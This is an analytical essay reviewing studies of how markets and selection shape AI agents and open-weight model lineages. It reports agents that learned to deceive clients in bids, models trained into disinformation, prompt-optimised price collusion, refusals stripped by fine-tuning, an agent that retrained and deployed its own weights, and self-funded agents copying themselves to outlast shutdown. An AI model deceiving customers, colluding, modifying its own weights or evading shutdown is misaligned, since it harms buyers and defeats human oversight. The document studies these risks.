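Pilgrim and colleagues kept or dropped agents based on cost and sales in a 25-round arithmetic market. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. Bankrupt agents were replaced by new agents with reworded copies of profitable prompts.

In the market that charged one unit per token, a typical founding agent used 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units a round, so it went bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that used 160 tokens would last until the 17th round, and one that used fewer than 100 would never go bankrupt. Average use was still 160 tokens in the last round, so the average agent was losing money and selection still favoured shorter answers.

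In the other market, tokens were free but each wrong answer carried a 500-unit fine. An agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it lost about 215 units a round, nearly as much as in the token market. At the final accuracy of 94%, it earned about 70, so bankruptcies became rare.

The neutral condition had no money. Two randomly chosen agents were removed each round, and randomly chosen parents supplied the new prompts. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

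| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Random survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The upward drift in accuracy under random survival was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but both markets ended with accuracy significantly different from the neutral condition's 67%. The token market also ended with significantly lower token use. Where errors were fined, token use grew to 443 tokens, which was not significantly different from the neutral condition's 383, so drift in the rewording may explain the increase. Without the neutral condition, the increase would have looked like an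 effect of the fines.

No agent needed a motive for this. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded their prompts knew the payment rule, and the model was told only to vary the prompts. Some of its rewordings happened to discourage explanation. Agents with those prompts spent less, stayed solvent and became parents, and further rewording made some of their prompts even terser. By the final rounds, prompts in the token market contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory" and "Do not write a single word". Where errors were fined, they contained "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". None of the agents knew that they had customers, although someone who read only the terse prompts might suspect an agent of cheating them.

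In eight of the ten runs of the token market, selection left only agents descended from a single founder. This never happened when survival was random, although about as many agents were replaced each round. When one founder takes over, the parts of its prompt that didn't help it survive spread too, so a company that copies its cheapest agent to every department may spread a flaw that one team could have contained.

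Accuracy collapsed because the agents had no way to answer correctly with few tokens. The correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy held whichever agents survived, but it depended on the task. The agents' only tool was for submitting answers. With a calculator, an agent could have multiplied five-digit numbers correctly in few tokens, and the charge on tokens might have favoured agents that used it. A business can therefore cut costs with less loss of accuracy by giving its agents tools or using a model that needs fewer words.

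### Agents that learn to win customers

Pilgrim and colleagues' agents did not sell anything. An agent that writes advertisements or bids for contracts succeeds by persuading someone, and false claims can be as persuasive as true ones. Three experiments have examined this kind of success. Their agents changed through training or revision, and no variant displaced another, so this was not evolution in the strict sense.

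In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini chose between two messages, and the writing model was trained on the one most preferred. In a second method, the writing model also learned to predict the personas' comments.

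The table shows results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its untrained version. GPT-4o judged which messages were harmful.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
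| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election statements also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. These increases occurred even though the models were told to stay truthful.

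The study's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged exactly the same share before and after training. Qwen's disinformation on the social media task nearly tripled, which is much stronger evidence of a trade-off, but Llama's fell on the same task.

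El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas defined by attributes such as age and income rather than by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% relative to their starting rates. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect of competition on honesty therefore depends partly on the audience.

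This is training, because the audiences' choices altered the weights of a single model. Selection could follow if a business then had to choose between the trained and untrained versions. Suppose the two versions of Qwen each write half of a company's social media posts, and each version's share of the next round's posts equals its share of the contests won. The average rate of disinformation would rise from 3.2% to 3.5% in one round.

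*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revised its own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and a client played by GPT-4o chose between them based only on their statements. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, considered why and rewrote its instructions once.

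When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its statements that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and deceived more. But before any revision, the six models made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. Because false claims were already so common, the experiment can't show how honest agents become dishonest.

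The size of the gain in win rates is also doubtful. Before revision, the two bidders' win rates added up to no more than 16%, although the client was told to name a winner. When unrevised agents debated each other over several turns, the rates always added up to 100%. Some of the gain may therefore come from a difference in how the sessions worked.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. Testing this would require a population of mostly deceptive bidders, a few honest ones and a rule that copies the winners, but their experiment had one agent and one revision. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini won every session after a revision guided by instructions not to lie. This doesn't settle whether honesty can compete, because the auditing model still counted more than five false claims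 per session. Unlike the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, these bidders had a reason to deceive, because they were given the task of winning and were informed when they failed.

In the third experiment, from Tian's *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), two GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products. Each saw the other's prices, but they could not communicate. After each round of four simulated markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the prompt that both sellers used. It did this three times.

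The sellers charged more than the competitive price from the start, as *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) had found with hand-written prompts. Rewriting the prompt did not significantly change total profits, but it made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to the monopoly level. For closeness to the monopoly level, the difference between the start and the third round had a p-value of 0.03, which would be about 0.09 after correcting for the three comparisons with the start. The rewritten prompts included advice to follow a rival's price increases, keep a stable discount and avoid matching the rival's price exactly.

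Because the sellers shared one prompt, price-cutting could not spread by taking business from a rival. Suppose two shops buy an item for $6, sell it for $10 and split 100 customers, so that each earns $200. If one cuts its price to $9 and takes all the customers, it earns $300 and the other earns nothing. Copying the more profitable shop's prompt would then spread price-cutting. Tian's model rewrote the shared prompt to maximise the sellers' combined profit, which falls from $400 to $300 in this example, so it would discourage the price cut.

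Tian's arrangement has a plausible commercial counterpart. A software company could supply the same pricing agent to competing shops and keep whichever version gave its clients the highest average profit. This selection between variants would favour collusion even if nobody at the company intended it. It requires versions that price differently, and changing the prompt can produce them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, agents whose prompt stressed long-run profit charged substantially more than agents whose prompt mentioned undercutting.

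### When buyers check the work

Buyers who check what they get will probably stop paying for wrong answers and broken promises. Accuracy reached 94% in the market that fined errors, which supports this. But the researchers in that market knew every correct answer, caught every error and charged five times the fee for each one, and few real buyers can do all three.

Pilgrim and colleagues have not yet tested a market that charges for both tokens and errors, but their results allow a rough calculation. The careful agents that evolved under fines used 443 tokens per answer and were wrong 6% of the time. The terse agents that evolved under token charges used 160 and were wrong 90% of the time. If tokens cost p each, buyers check a share c of answers, and each detected error costs the agent F, the careful agent is more profitable when

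c × F × (0.90 − 0.06) > p × (443 − 160)

The left side is what the careful agent saves in penalties, and the right side is what it spends on extra tokens. With a fee of 100 units per answer, the required amount of checking is as follows.

| Cost per token | Penalty for a detected error | Share of answers buyers must check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 500 units | 67% |
| 1 unit | 100 units (a refund) | Even 100% is not enough |
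| 0.1 units | 100 units | 34% |
| 0.01 units | 100 units | 3.4% |

In the experiment, tokens were so expensive that a founding agent's answer cost about three times what it earned. At that extreme price, a refund won't protect accuracy even if buyers catch every mistake. When tokens cost little compared with the value of the work, checking one answer in 30 is enough. Token charges therefore threaten accuracy most in cheap, high-volume work, where computing takes up much of the fee and nobody has time to check individual answers.

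Checking also becomes less worthwhile as agents improve. If checking an answer costs a buyer $1 and an undetected error does $20 of damage, checking saves money only while more than 5% of answers are wrong. Once accuracy rises above 95%, buyers who weigh these costs will stop checking, and careless agents will regain their advantage. Self-interested buyers may therefore keep the error rate near 5% instead of eliminating errors.

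Software is one of the easier products to check, because programmers can run tests on the code. Programming made up nearly half of recent OpenRouter traffic, and Demirer and colleagues found that its buyers used the most capable models on average. Translation buyers used the least capable models and paid $0.17 per million input tokens. Many people who need a translation can't read the result, so they have little basis for choosing a more accurate model, though translation may also be an easier task.

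Hosts of open-weight models are also hard to judge from the outside, because a customer who receives a bad answer can't easily tell whether the model or the host is at fault. A buyer can test hosts fairly cheaply by sending them all the same questions with known answers, then drop the ones that do badly. A buyer who compares only prices and response times won't find these bad hosts.

Clients often find out whether a bidder can deliver only after awarding the contract. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the client would discover on the 15th day that its website was not finished, when the bidder already had the job. A client could respond with a bad review or take its next job elsewhere, but the experiment included neither reviews nor repeat business. Its results therefore apply best to one-off contracts between strangers, and least to a supplier that needs the same customer to come back every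 month.

In politics and social media, the audience may have no reason to check. One of El and Zou's trained models wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the source article said at least 78. A reader who shares the post loses nothing by the mistake. A shopper who buys a phone case because of an invented claim about its material might notice, but may not bother to return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. In their test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, the participants judged the text without receiving the product.

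The seller could check the pitches instead, since it sees far more of them than any one customer does, and American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices. But, as in an A/B test, the harm is much harder to measure than the gain. The seller could reliably detect Llama's 5.9-point advantage after about 560 customer choices. To detect the rise in misrepresentation from 2.28% to 2.60% as reliably, it would have to check about 36,000 pitches from each version against the product facts.

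## Copies, fine-tunes and merges of open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model and publish the resulting variant, whereas a business that replaces one AI agent with another usually picks from what a few companies sell. Many people publish their variants on Hugging Face, a website that hosted about 2.7 million public models in February 2026. Uploaders often name the model they started from, so researchers can draw family trees of these models, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for ChatGPT.

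### Five ways to make a descendant

| Method | What the descendant receives | Closest biological process | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the parent's weights, adjusted by further training | Copying with mutation | The developer chooses the training data, so the changes are not random |
| Adapter | The parent's weights unchanged, plus a small file of changes | A plasmid, a loop of DNA that a bacterium can gain or lose | The adapter is useless without a suitable parent |
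| Quantisation | The same weights, stored less precisely | Copying with small errors | Rounding the same weights in the same way gives the same errors |
| Merging | Weights calculated from two or more parents | Sexual recombination | Many merges average the parents instead of taking some parts from each |
| Distillation | The parent's answers, used as training examples | Teaching | The pupil can come from an unrelated family |

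Quantisation is a form of compression. It lets a model run faster and in less memory, usually with a small loss of quality.

Averaging reduces the variation that evolution depends on. A child with two biological parents gets each gene whole from one of them, so rare variants survive. If everyone merged random pairs of models by averaging, the variance of each weight would halve in every generation, and only about 3% would be left after five. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this objection against Darwin in 1867, when biologists thought inheritance worked by blending. But averaged weights don't necessarily produce averaged behaviour, and merging is the least common method the censuses count.

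A family tree based on weights puts distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, in the wrong place. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models, from the open-weight families of Alibaba and Meta, on answers from its own model R1. Their weights descend from Qwen or Llama, but much of how they reason comes from R1.

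### The measured family trees

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face. About 750,000 named a usable parent. After removing faulty links, the researchers had a network of 685,139 models, including 61,386 with no recorded parent. The network contained 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantised copies and 14,455 merges, with some models in more than one category.

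Some models have far more children than others. Among models with at least five children, the number of children roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.92. On that curve, about one in eight of these models has 50 or more children, and about one in 70 has 500 or more. A single connected group contains 44% of the network, including several widely used older models.

Fewer than one in 20 derived models had recorded descendants of their own (29,286 of roughly 624,000). In an earlier census, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 children, 13 of them quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes had children in turn, although the whole tree grew to 147 models over five generations. Boudry's standard for evolved deception requires many generations, and so far few recorded lines are long enough to meet it. The trees look more like repeated single rounds of variation on a large company's latest release.

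Wei and colleagues also measured whether a new model draws developers away from its parent. They looked at the models that appeared in the 90 days after its release, and counted those that built on the new model only (X), on its parent only (Z) and on both (Y). Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their index is

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

The index runs from −1, if everyone stays with the parent, to 1, if everyone moves to the child. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1. Values were usually positive only for models with about 149 or more children. The index can score a successful model low if its parent is famous. For example, a fine-tune with ten descendants, far more than most models ever have, scores −0.98 if its parent gained 1,000 in the same period.

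These trees leave out some of the most important inheritance. Wei and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's records may not link Qwen3 to its predecessor, Qwen2. Distillation has no category of its own, and it is becoming harder to trace. Someone who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't tell which other model wrote its training examples. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025.

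### What children keep and lose

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models, treating each model's metadata, such as its licence, language and task tags, as its DNA. Related models had more similar metadata than random pairs did. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If mutations were random, each fine-tune would resemble the parent more, because one round of mutation would separate it from the parent and two would separate it from its sibling.

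The children must therefore be changing in the same direction.

| Trait | Usual change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Different in 15% of cases, mostly moving from restrictive company licences to permissive or "copyleft" ones |
| Languages | Fewer, and more often only English |
| Task | Different in 23% of cases, for example from filling in missing words to generating text |
| Documentation | About half as long, and more often generated by software |

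Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to pressures from the market or from developers' habits. If so, thousands of developers can push models in one direction without coordinating. But part of the resemblance between models may come from the tools. About 30% of derivative models have documentation that contains the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and two unrelated developers who use the same training software may end up with the same tags. The language data also includes only the languages that uploaders listed, so a derivative model whose page lists only English may still answer in French.

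The change in licences affects safety more directly. Google's licence for its Gemma models bans certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms too. When a derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Relabelling a model doesn't necessarily cancel the original terms, and Laufer and colleagues note that it may breach them. But someone who downloads a model built on the relabelled one may never learn that the restrictions existed.

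Comparing parent models with their children measures the transmission term of the Price equation, so it doesn't show which models were selected. The measurement is exact if fitness means the number of children, because a parent with 500 children appears in 500 pairs. Measuring the selection term would require comparing the models that became parents, weighted by their number of children, with all the models that could have become parents.

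Documentation length shows why the difference between selection and transmission matters. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. When popularity was measured by downloads, the median popular model had 451 words of documentation and the median unpopular one had 234. If popular models also have more children, selection favours long documentation while copying shortens it. Suppose the average model has 240 words, the models that people build on have 480, and each child has half as many as its parent. Selection adds 240 words, transmission removes 240, and the average stays the same. Anyone who looked only at the children would wrongly conclude that developers prefer models with short documentation.

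### What a download counts

Hugging Face displays each model's downloads and likes, either of which could serve as a fitness measure. Users can sort models by either number, so both also influence which models people find and choose next. An early lead can therefore grow by itself, and a large difference in how many children models have doesn't prove an equally large difference in quality.

Likes and downloads agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.36 in Wu and colleagues' sample. Likes are too scarce to rank most models. Of 967,002 models that were at least six months old and large enough to contain real weights, only 7% had two or more likes. Quantised copies made up 15% of the most-liked models but 31% of the unpopular ones, whereas the difference was negligible when popularity was measured by downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest that people use these copies as convenient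 versions of a model they already know and don't give them separate likes.

A classifier using only documentation, files and tags could tell which of two models, one popular and one unpopular, had more downloads about 86% of the time. Popularity can therefore be predicted this well without any measure of the models' behaviour. This doesn't prove that good documentation causes downloads, since careful developers may both write more documentation and build better models.

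Download counts are also a poor measure of how much people use a model. Hugging Face's public figures can include any request for a model's files, even one made by a program. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, software for running language models, whose automated tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone used. They therefore counted each user at most once a day for each model and, for many comparisons, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Downloads can also undercount use, because a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and answer millions of questions with it.

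The way researchers count downloads can change which model family appears more popular. Under Longpre and colleagues' rules, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025 and Qwen had 4.6%. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used less heavily filtered counts for about 1,500 leading language models and found Qwen far ahead of every other family, with 942 million downloads by March 2026. The two studies also cover different periods and sets of models, so the counting rules may not explain the whole reversal.

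Counting offspring gives yet another ranking of models. In Laufer and colleagues' census, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the one with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Quantised copies and adapters seldom have children, even when people download them often. The measures agree better when whole model families are compared, and Lambert and Brand consider downloads a reasonable guide to adoption. Llama is an exception. In early 2026 developers still based 11% of new derivatives on it, but it was no longer among the ten open models that processed the most text on OpenRouter.

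The number of children a model has is the better measure of fitness in a selection experiment, because it determines which traits later models can inherit. Usage is better for estimating present harm, since a model with a million users can do plenty of damage even if it has no children.

### The hardware as a selector

Many people choose a model because it fits on their computer. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters accounted for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The average rose so much more because a few users moved to very large models while most stayed with small ones.

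Intermediaries repackage large companies' models so that they run on ordinary machines. Three such groups, LM Studio's community, Comfy and MLX's community, together received over 22% of downloads of recent models. They don't need to change a model's character on purpose, but they decide which models get a convenient version on the first day and how much precision to give up. If a trait held up in full-size testing but failed after compression, their users would encounter the failure and the original developer might never see it.

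Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can create a large lead in adoption, because users can switch to whichever open model is best. The best Chinese model overtook the best American one on Arena's leaderboard in December 2024, and Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in summer 2025.

When one model family becomes dominant, its peculiarities spread with it, as the winning founder's did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen was the base for 1% of the derivatives published in January 2024 and 69% of those published in February 2026. Developers presumably chose Qwen for its range of sizes, its licence or its test scores, but they also got every quirk that Alibaba's training had left in the weights.

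### How refusals disappear

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, existing safeguards of this kind have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning by someone who wants to remove them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken them without the developer intending or noticing it.

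Later training tends to damage whatever an earlier stage added superficially, so a lineage can lose a safeguard without any pressure against safety. Bad behaviour can erode in the same way. Researchers who build model organisms of misalignment have seen a misbehaviour vanish after unrelated training.

Some people deliberately remove refusals from a model and publish the result for users who find refusals annoying or want help that the original withholds. Others have fine-tuned and shared open models for harmful uses. Both groups are breeders, since they choose a trait and produce it. Whether these variants then spread at the expense of others is a question about selection.

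Accidental loss, breeding and selection can each lower the refusal rate that users encounter. To separate their effects, suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests. A hundred people publish fine-tunes of it, and ordinary training lowers the rate to 80% in each. Two of these people then remove refusals from their fine-tunes altogether, and those two variants attract 30% of all downloads.

| Stage | Average refusal rate | Change |
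|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | |
| After ordinary fine-tuning of all 100 | 80% | −10 points, accidental loss |
| After two people remove refusals | 78.4% | −1.6 points, breeding |
| After weighting by downloads | 56% | −22.4 points, selection |

Training software that checks refusals before and after each run would help with the first loss but not the last, which depends on what users want and how prominently a platform displays the variants that provide it.

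Researchers don't know how much of the change in refusals among open-weight models comes from selection, accidental loss or deliberate removal. Laufer and colleagues tracked licences, languages and tasks, and Wu and colleagues' 31 features describe documentation, files and tags, but neither group tested whether the models refused anything. A direct study would give the same dangerous requests to a random sample of parent models and their children, and record each model's downloads and offspring. The change in refusals from parent to child would give the transmission term, and the link between refusals and offspring would give the selection term. To separate accidental from deliberate loss, the researchers would also have to find out what each developer intended.

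### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who expects refusals to disappear can try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues investigated this approach by filtering text before training instead of adding safeguards afterwards. Removing a refusal gives someone access to what the model already knows, but if the model never learned the dangerous material, that person has to find it and teach it to the model. This lack of knowledge should also survive copying better than a refusal does, since harmless fine-tuning can't restore facts that its data doesn't contain.

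The Chinese laboratory Moonshot applied the idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering undid less than a sixth of the new model's gain.

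The likely explanation is a correlated response. Customers and developers select for programming skill, and a model that understands software well can work out many attacks without having read about them. Filtering should work better against dangers that depend on specialised facts than against those that follow from general ability. Moonshot published the weights in early November, so anyone with suitable material can now try to restore what the company removed. How many people try will depend on demand, which may be low because the model already scores 81%.

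### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these cases a person decides to make the descendant. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which an agent made that decision. In the experiments, two instances of an open-weight model ran in the same system and loaded from the same file of weights. One worked as a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

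The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented, and at first it got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly, but did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, the weights, and evaluation and training tools, and it could deploy a new model.

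The agent traced the wrong outputs to the model it shared with the application, trained that model further and swapped in the new version. The application and all future instances of the agent then ran on the altered weights. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

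The side effects resemble those in human-made lineages. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal that the model had learned. Each change affected every service because they all shared the same weights. By contrast, a person who fine-tunes a model and publishes the result leaves the original in place.

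The agent had a goal stated as an outcome, and training was one of the standard ways to reach it, so it didn't need to want to alter itself or to survive. Training was also an unusually sensible choice in this set-up, because the model couldn't have known a language that the researchers had just made up. An agent that can edit a company's code but not the weights could propose the same training but not carry it out. How often agents do this outside the laboratory will depend mostly on how many companies give one agent the weights, the training tools and the power to deploy.

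This was also not yet evolution by selection, because the agent made and installed a variant but there was no population of rival variants with unequal numbers of descendants. Selection would occur if several copies of the system each modified their model, the company kept the one with the fewest complaints, and the process repeated. Each generation would then train the next, so a change that made an agent more likely to retrain its model could speed up later changes. Some researchers are already studying deliberate versions of this self-modification. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) has a model edit its own weights, and also tests it on repairing a damaged copy of itself.

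Irregular recommends that companies use separate controls for whether an agent may modify the model at all and for who evaluates and approves the result. In selection terms, a person would again have to approve a new variant before it is first copied.

### A release that nobody can recall

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update from ChatGPT in about 24 hours. The publisher of an open-weight model can delete the model's page and ask people to stop using it, but copies on other people's machines keep working, and the publisher usually doesn't know who has them. Any descendants of the model may have different names but the same flaw, and those without recorded parents are hard to find.

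Negative selection still happens, but only as each user decides to switch models. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. If use of a flawed model declined at that rate, it would take about nine months to halve. Better rivals caused much of Meta's decline, and news of a serious flaw might persuade people to switch sooner. However, Meta's share of new derivatives doesn't measure how many existing copies people have deleted.

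Publishing a corrected version of a model has a limited effect. In Wei and colleagues' network, most developers continued to build on the parent after a new child appeared, and automated software can keep fetching an old model for years. A developer could make adoption more likely by releasing the correction in every common size and format on the same day, so that intermediaries and their users have no practical reason to keep the old version.

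That works for flaws that users dislike. But if the flaw is that the model will help with an attack, the people who value it most will keep the old copy.

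## Agents that pay for their own computing

Somebody still pays for the machines that run unrecalled copies of an open-weight model. A few projects try to replace that person with agents that would earn money, rent their own computers and stop running when the money runs out. In some designs, the agents would also pay for copies of themselves.

An agent that pays for its own computing keeps running only while its budget lasts. The budget is usually a cryptocurrency wallet, which software can control without a bank account or a legal identity. A copy of the agent inherits whatever its parent transfers to the new machine, such as code, prompts and memory. Firms also drop agents that lose money, but a manager can reject a profitable agent that cheats customers, whereas an agent that pays for itself doesn't need anyone's approval to keep running.

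*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a system that works unsupervised, pays its own costs, adapts to change, and can move or copy itself between hosts. An agent that can pay its bills but can't move or copy itself stops running when its host closes the account. If it can also start copies on other hosts, its lineage can continue after any one copy is shut down.

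### When a line of agents grows

Suppose an agent earns r dollars a month and costs c to run, a new copy costs k, and there is a chance d each month that someone shuts the agent down. The surplus buys (r − c)/k copies a month, and the agent lasts 1/d months on average. If all the surplus goes into copying, the expected number of copies per agent is

(r − c) / (k × d)

Above 1, the line tends to grow, and below 1 it dies out. The figures in this table are invented.

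| Case | r | c | k | d | Copies per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small surplus | $330 | $300 | $500 | 10% | 0.6 |
| Revenue 9% higher | $360 | $300 | $500 | 10% | 1.2 |
| The same, with every price halved | $180 | $150 | $250 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Costs halved, revenue down 60% | $144 | $150 | $250 | 10% | None, as it can't pay its rent |
| Illegal work, more shutdowns | $500 | $300 | $500 | 30% | 1.3 |

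Raising revenue from $330 to $360 doubles the number of copies an agent can pay for, because it can spend only its surplus on copying. Even at $360, the lineage grows by just 2% a month and takes about three years to double.

The formula also assumes that agents never lose their savings. An agent with a surplus of $60 a month needs nine months to save $500. If its savings disappear whenever someone shuts it down, the expected number of copies falls from 1.2 to about 0.75, and the line dies out. For the line to grow, each agent would need about $372 a month in revenue instead of just over $350. Agents can avoid this loss by pooling their money, but whoever controls the shared wallet could then stop them all.

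Qu and colleagues expect early developers to share a wallet with their agents or tax the agents' surplus, since otherwise the developers earn nothing. In the $360 case, a tax of more than a sixth of the surplus turns growth into decline. If an error or a rewritten instruction made one agent stop paying the tax, its descendants would multiply faster than relatives that still paid it. Selection would therefore favour agents that send their developer nothing, even if no agent had independence as a goal.

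Falling AI prices reduce the income an agent needs to pay for its own computing. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes how models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are becoming more capable and easier to run on cheap hardware. Qu and colleagues cite a model whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. An agent with that income and those costs would have about $32 left for servers, fees and mistakes.

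When models get cheaper, a self-funded agent's competitors can use them too, so the price of what it sells, such as blog posts, also falls. If revenue, running costs and the price of a copy all fall by half, the number of copies the agent can afford doesn't change. If revenue falls faster than costs, the agent eventually can't cover them and its lineage dies out. A self-funded agent benefits only from savings that its rivals don't share, and it probably has extra expenses, such as replacing accounts that platforms have closed.

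Its most durable source of profit may therefore be work that supervised firms refuse to do. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking revenue may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. Spam could also become more common without any agent discovering this, if agents differ and the ones that send spam can afford more copies. In the last row of the table, illegal work triples the risk of shutdown but still produces more copies than honest work at $360 a month.

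### Projects that claim to do it

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, is an early example. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC article whose headline describes it as a crypto millionaire. They also note that most such agents get their money from a single source, typically a meme coin, a cryptocurrency people buy mainly because of a joke or trend. A rise in the coin's price can pay for years of computing, but the price depends on traders' attention, and a rise doesn't show that the agent can earn a regular income from work.

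Spore.fun, launched in 2024, went further by letting agents with wallets reproduce and compete in a shared environment. On paper, this meets Lewontin's conditions, but we would need lineage records like those Rana and Singh propose to show that the agents evolved. Qu and colleagues cite the project as an attempt at self-sovereignty but consider it still limited in both earning and adapting.

The boldest claims concern Automaton, an open-source agent from entrepreneur Sigil Wen's Conway project. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of a February interview, reports that thousands of these agents were already running, upgrading themselves and competing for revenue on prediction markets and software platforms, and that they had used up $1,000 server credits within minutes. These claims come from a promoter, and the only dollar figure is for spending. SourcePulse's *automaton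 by Conway-Research* lists about 4,500 stars for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars measure programmers' interest, not the agents' earnings.

Thousands of agents could be running even if the agents did not sustain themselves. Suppose enthusiasts launch 100 agents a month, each with a surplus of $30 and a 10% monthly chance of shutdown. Each agent leaves an average of 0.6 copies, so every line eventually dies out, but the population levels off at 2,500 because people keep launching more. To distinguish this from self-sustaining growth, someone would have to count the agents whose parents paid for them from earnings.

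### Servers that reproduce

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) reports counts of births and deaths in a fleet of rented servers that distribute freely licensed videos and hold Bitcoin wallets. The system does not use a language model. Every 12 hours, each server's software checks how many days of rent it can afford. If it has less than two days left, it sends its money to the richest server it can find and lets its lease expire. If it has plenty left, it rents another server, installs its own code on it and gives it 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.

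The researchers tested the real server code against simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and the rental market. With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153. In another run, the fleet had income and lasted 510 days, until the researchers' computer crashed. That run had 268 server births and 190 deaths.

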